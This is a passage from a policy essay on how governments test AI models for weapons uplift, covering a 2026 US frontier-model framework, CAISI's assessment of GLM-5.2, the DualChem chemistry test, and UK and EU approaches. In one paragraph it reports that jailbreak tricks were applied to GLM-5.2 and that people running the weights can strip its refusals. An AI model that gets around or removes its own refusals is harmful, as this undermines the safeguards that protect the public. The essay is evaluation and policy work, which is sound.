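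The memorandum's legal status is also unclear. It carried out part of an executive order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025. Revoking the order didn't necessarily cancel the memorandum, and the White House doesn't appear to have said publicly whether agencies must still follow it. The TRAINS announcement still credited the memorandum after NIST updated the page in May 2026, but that wording dates from 2024. It would be risky for a developer to plan a release around a nuclear test that the government may no longer intend to offer.

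### The 2026 framework for access before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

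The tests are classified and cover only "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The section on testing doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so even a developer that takes part may learn nothing about weapons uplift from the tests.

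The order's text doesn't exclude open-weight models or small developers, but press accounts of the finished framework suggest that officials did exclude open weights. They differ on how far the exemption goes:

- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes a closed meeting on 4 August at which the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing.
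- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people who said that the framework would not apply to open-weight models at all.
- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption includes models made by American companies.

The simplest reading is that all open-weight models are exempt and that some reporters were more interested in the Chinese ones. Outsiders can't check this because the White House didn't publish the framework after finishing it in August. More than 25 organisations asked for its release in September. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still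 listed which models the framework covers as an unknown in *The Many Open Questions*.

The framework is voluntary, so it wouldn't have required small developers to do anything even without the exemption. The exemption is a favour to groups that fear paperwork, but it mostly prevents groups that want a test from getting one through the framework.

### Testing after release

The government doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model once it is public. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI staff downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They checked their setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. Other testers should do the same, because a small mistake in the settings can make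 a model look weaker than it is.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. On a private set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed.

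These results concern GLM-5.2's willingness to answer. Other models judged whether it had complied, and CAISI measured detail by the share of relevant keywords in each answer. CAISI did not check accuracy, so a wrong answer that used the right vocabulary could score well for detail. It tested the model with its built-in refusals intact, but acknowledges that people who run the weights themselves can remove those refusals. The assessment did not test weapons knowledge. Reflection's comparison of open-weight models is more informative about what GLM-5.2 knows.

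CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release. CAISI could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded, whatever it found. The testing took at most 22 days, so if Z.ai had sent the weights three weeks before release, CAISI could probably have given it the results in time.

Late tests still have some value. If CAISI found that a public model gave real help with a weapon, the government could warn the companies that sell DNA or chemicals, and other developers would have a better baseline for judging marginal risk. A small group planning to build on GLM-5.2 can also use the assessment to learn that the model's refusals in biology are weaker than those of American models.

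CAISI has looked for companies to host such tests. Hansen, in the trade publication MeriTalk, describes a notice seeking firms that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models and keep no record of the questions or answers. A leaked record of the questions would be an information hazard. Replies were due on 10 March, and NIST expected to award a contract by the summer, but it's unclear whether it did.

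Even late results may now be hard to get. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began in August to ask why. If so, the GLM-5.2 assessment may be one of its last public ones. Private tests can inform officials, but a small developer can't compare its own model with unpublished results.

### Guidance and a chemistry test

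Governments can also publish guidance for developers who never send them a model. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence"). Such guidance is easy to share, and a public draft can be read without a clearance. It can help a small developer avoid designing a useless trial, but the developer still needs to recruit participants and have their work graded.

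In October CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, produced a chemistry test called DualChem. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions, chosen by experts and reviewed by people with doctorates, about work that could be used for good or harm. Roughly 30 leading models took the test, generally scoring about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question's possible harmful use.

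DualChem adds to what little public evidence there is on chemistry. Scale's researchers say it shows how much uplift a novice could get, but it is a set of questions and has no comparison group.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argues that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. He is probably right, but if the questions are private, a small developer needs Scale or CAISI to run the test for it. FedScoop doesn't mention such a service.

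### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to the Associated Press. CAISI receives $10 million a year, so UK AISI must have roughly $80 million. UK AISI's written tests and laboratory studies with novices are among the best evidence on biological uplift, and it also tests models on chemistry.

Small developers benefit mainly from what UK AISI publishes. Its researchers helped develop the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and anyone can use its free testing software, Inspect. CAISI used Inspect for some of the GLM-5.2 tests. But UK AISI focuses on the most advanced models, and it doesn't appear to offer weapons-risk testing to small developers on request.

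The European Union comes closer to recognising the problem. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a chapter on severe risks, including CBRN weapons. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Most small groups never train a model with that much computation.

A small company that does cross the threshold and signs the Code must generally have qualified outsiders evaluate its model. It is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Small and medium-sized companies can also ask the EU's AI Office for help, which the office may provide.

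This rule is humane because it doesn't punish a company for failing to find experts who aren't available, but it also lets the company release the model without the outside test. The AI Office "may" help but isn't required to, and it can't supply American nuclear secrets in any case.

### Secrecy, and verdicts without reasons

The strongest reason to rely on governments is that they have the classified information needed to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons. A private evaluator can't lawfully use that information without clearance.

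The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. A mandatory review would at least oblige the government to deal with small developers. But it would also let the government delay a release for reasons it can't disclose. That is harder to accept than a secret verdict the developer is free to ignore.

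Mingyan Liu makes a related objection to the 2026 order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE, as outside assessors. These independent organisations work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

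Her proposal is about hacking, but it would also suit nuclear tests. If the NNSA told a university group that its model had failed, the group still couldn't see the reasons, but a second cleared team could regrade the answers and check that the NNSA hadn't mistaken plausible nonsense for a weapon design. A review would take extra time, which matters if the group has only a month, so it seems reasonable to require one only when the model fails the first grading.

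Secrecy causes more trouble for developers outside the United States. CAISI's five agreements are all with American companies, and a volunteer project in Brazil couldn't turn to its own government for help with testing, because that government doesn't know how to design a nuclear weapon. The project could send its model to the United States, but officials there could tell it very little beyond the verdict. It might also hesitate to give early access to the model to a taskforce that includes the Defense Department and the NSA.

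An open-weight project has less reason than a closed one to worry about giving government agencies early access to its model, since they can download it on release day. The bigger problem is getting the agencies interested. A Chinese company might refuse early access on principle, or its government might forbid it. The agencies could then test the model only after release, which is too late.

### Laboratories and the appearance of weapons work

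Governments also own laboratories that would be expensive to duplicate. Jill Hruby, who led the NNSA in 2024, made this case in the Energy Department's statement on the memorandum. She called the department "unique among federal agencies" in combining science with national security. The Los Alamos pilot relied on such a laboratory, and any chemical test with real agents would probably need one.

But outsiders could mistake testing in these laboratories for the start of a weapons programme, a problem that private laboratories mostly avoid. Officials in a secret biology laboratory might, for example, ask a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, then check whether its suggestions would work. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes, but it has no inspectors who could confirm that the purpose was protective. A rival government might assume the tests were for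 weapons and begin similar work.

The 2024 memorandum addressed this danger by directing the agencies planning classified biological and chemical tests to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". It didn't specify the safeguards, but some seem fairly obvious. Officials could rely on written questions and harmless substitutes, announce that the programme exists, publish the kinds of test they run while keeping the questions private, and invite scientists from friendly countries to watch.

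The best protection is probably to keep biological testing unclassified unless there is a specific reason for secrecy. Most of the relevant knowledge is public, and SecureBio and Active Site have shown that researchers can publish a test's design without publishing a recipe. A classified test might be worthwhile if it used intelligence about what a particular group was attempting, but a small developer doesn't usually need that information to decide whether to release a model.

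### One test for many developers

Sharing one test is much cheaper than having every developer write its own. If a test costs *F* to write and *r* to run on one model, *n* developers pay a total of *n*(*F* + *r*) when each writes its own and *F* + *nr* when they share one, so sharing saves (*n* − 1)*F*. For 30 developers and a test that costs $200,000 to write, about what WMDP cost, the saving is $5.8 million. Experts also have to write only one test instead of 30 similar ones.

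This is a good argument for a shared tester, but the tester doesn't have to be a government. SecureBio already writes tests that many companies use. A government's advantage is that it can serve developers who can't pay and keep doing so when donors lose interest.

CAISI would need far more capacity for this. Its entire $10 million a year would pay for about five laboratory trials like Active Site's. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lasted four days in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

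More staff would help, but CAISI wouldn't need experts to examine every model closely. Suppose that 200 small developers each sent it one model a year, and that a full examination took four experts two weeks. Examining all 200 would take 1,600 expert-weeks, or about 35 people working all year. If CAISI ran automated tests on every model and passed only the ten most capable to the experts, it would need 80 expert-weeks, or fewer than two people. (These numbers are invented, but the difference would be large under most plausible ones.) The automated tests would miss some dangerous models, especially specialised biology tools that do badly on general tests, so those tools would need their own tests.

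CAISI would still have to decide which models to examine first. So far it has started with the strongest, which is right for most purposes. But when two models have similar abilities, it should examine the open-weight one first, because the developer can't fix that model after release. The 2026 framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which is the wrong priority, at least for allocating scarce testers.

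### The government as customer and judge

A government that tests models also buys them, and it may want things from their makers that are unrelated to safety. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was ongoing when the company renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. Tom's Hardware writes that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge called "Orwellian". It also cites a report that White House officials were worried about Burns's past work for Anthropic before he lost his job at CAISI.

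None of this proves that anyone changed a test result. But a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to wonder whether a bad result was a punishment. The public might also question a good result for a company if government scientists rely on its model, as Los Alamos relies on OpenAI's.

The concern grew in the autumn, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and both would matter to a small developer, which needs a tester that has staff and that others trust.

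A small developer is less exposed to this conflict in one respect, because the government probably doesn't buy anything from it. But it has no lawyers or allies in Congress to help it contest an unfair verdict. Publishing test methods would help, as would establishing the testing body in law. Members of Congress have drafted bills to do this for CAISI, but Congress had not passed any by May 2026.

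### Whether private evaluators would be enough

Many people think private and nonprofit evaluators can do most of this work. The Trump administration largely took this view in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed with large AI companies on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that companies promise to monitor their models for risks, including biological and chemical threats, and to have an external auditor or evaluator check whether their controls work. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

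The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would also rely on "independent risk evaluations". It proposes letting large companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they should regularly publish the weights of capable models that pass such evaluations. This would make pre-release testing of open weights routine. If the evaluators published their methods, smaller developers could copy them.

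Private testers have a fairly good record outside the nuclear field. SecureBio and Active Site produced much of the best evidence in biology, and CAISI itself turned to Scale for a chemistry test. It's hard to name a biological test in the public record that only a government could have run.

The weakness of private testing is that the developer usually chooses and pays the tester. The Associated Press points out that large AI companies can limit what evaluators see and can stop using them. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks on real harms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what role government testing is supposed to play if companies hire their own evaluators.

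One sensible role for governments is to serve developers who can't afford an auditor. The accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) can all pay for one, but an evaluator that depends on fees has little reason to take on a volunteer project. For biology, the government could pay SecureBio or a similar group to test any capable open-weight model whose developer asks at least a month before release, and wouldn't need to run any tests itself. At the scale of the automated tests that Reflection ran, this would probably cost much less than a single laboratory trial.
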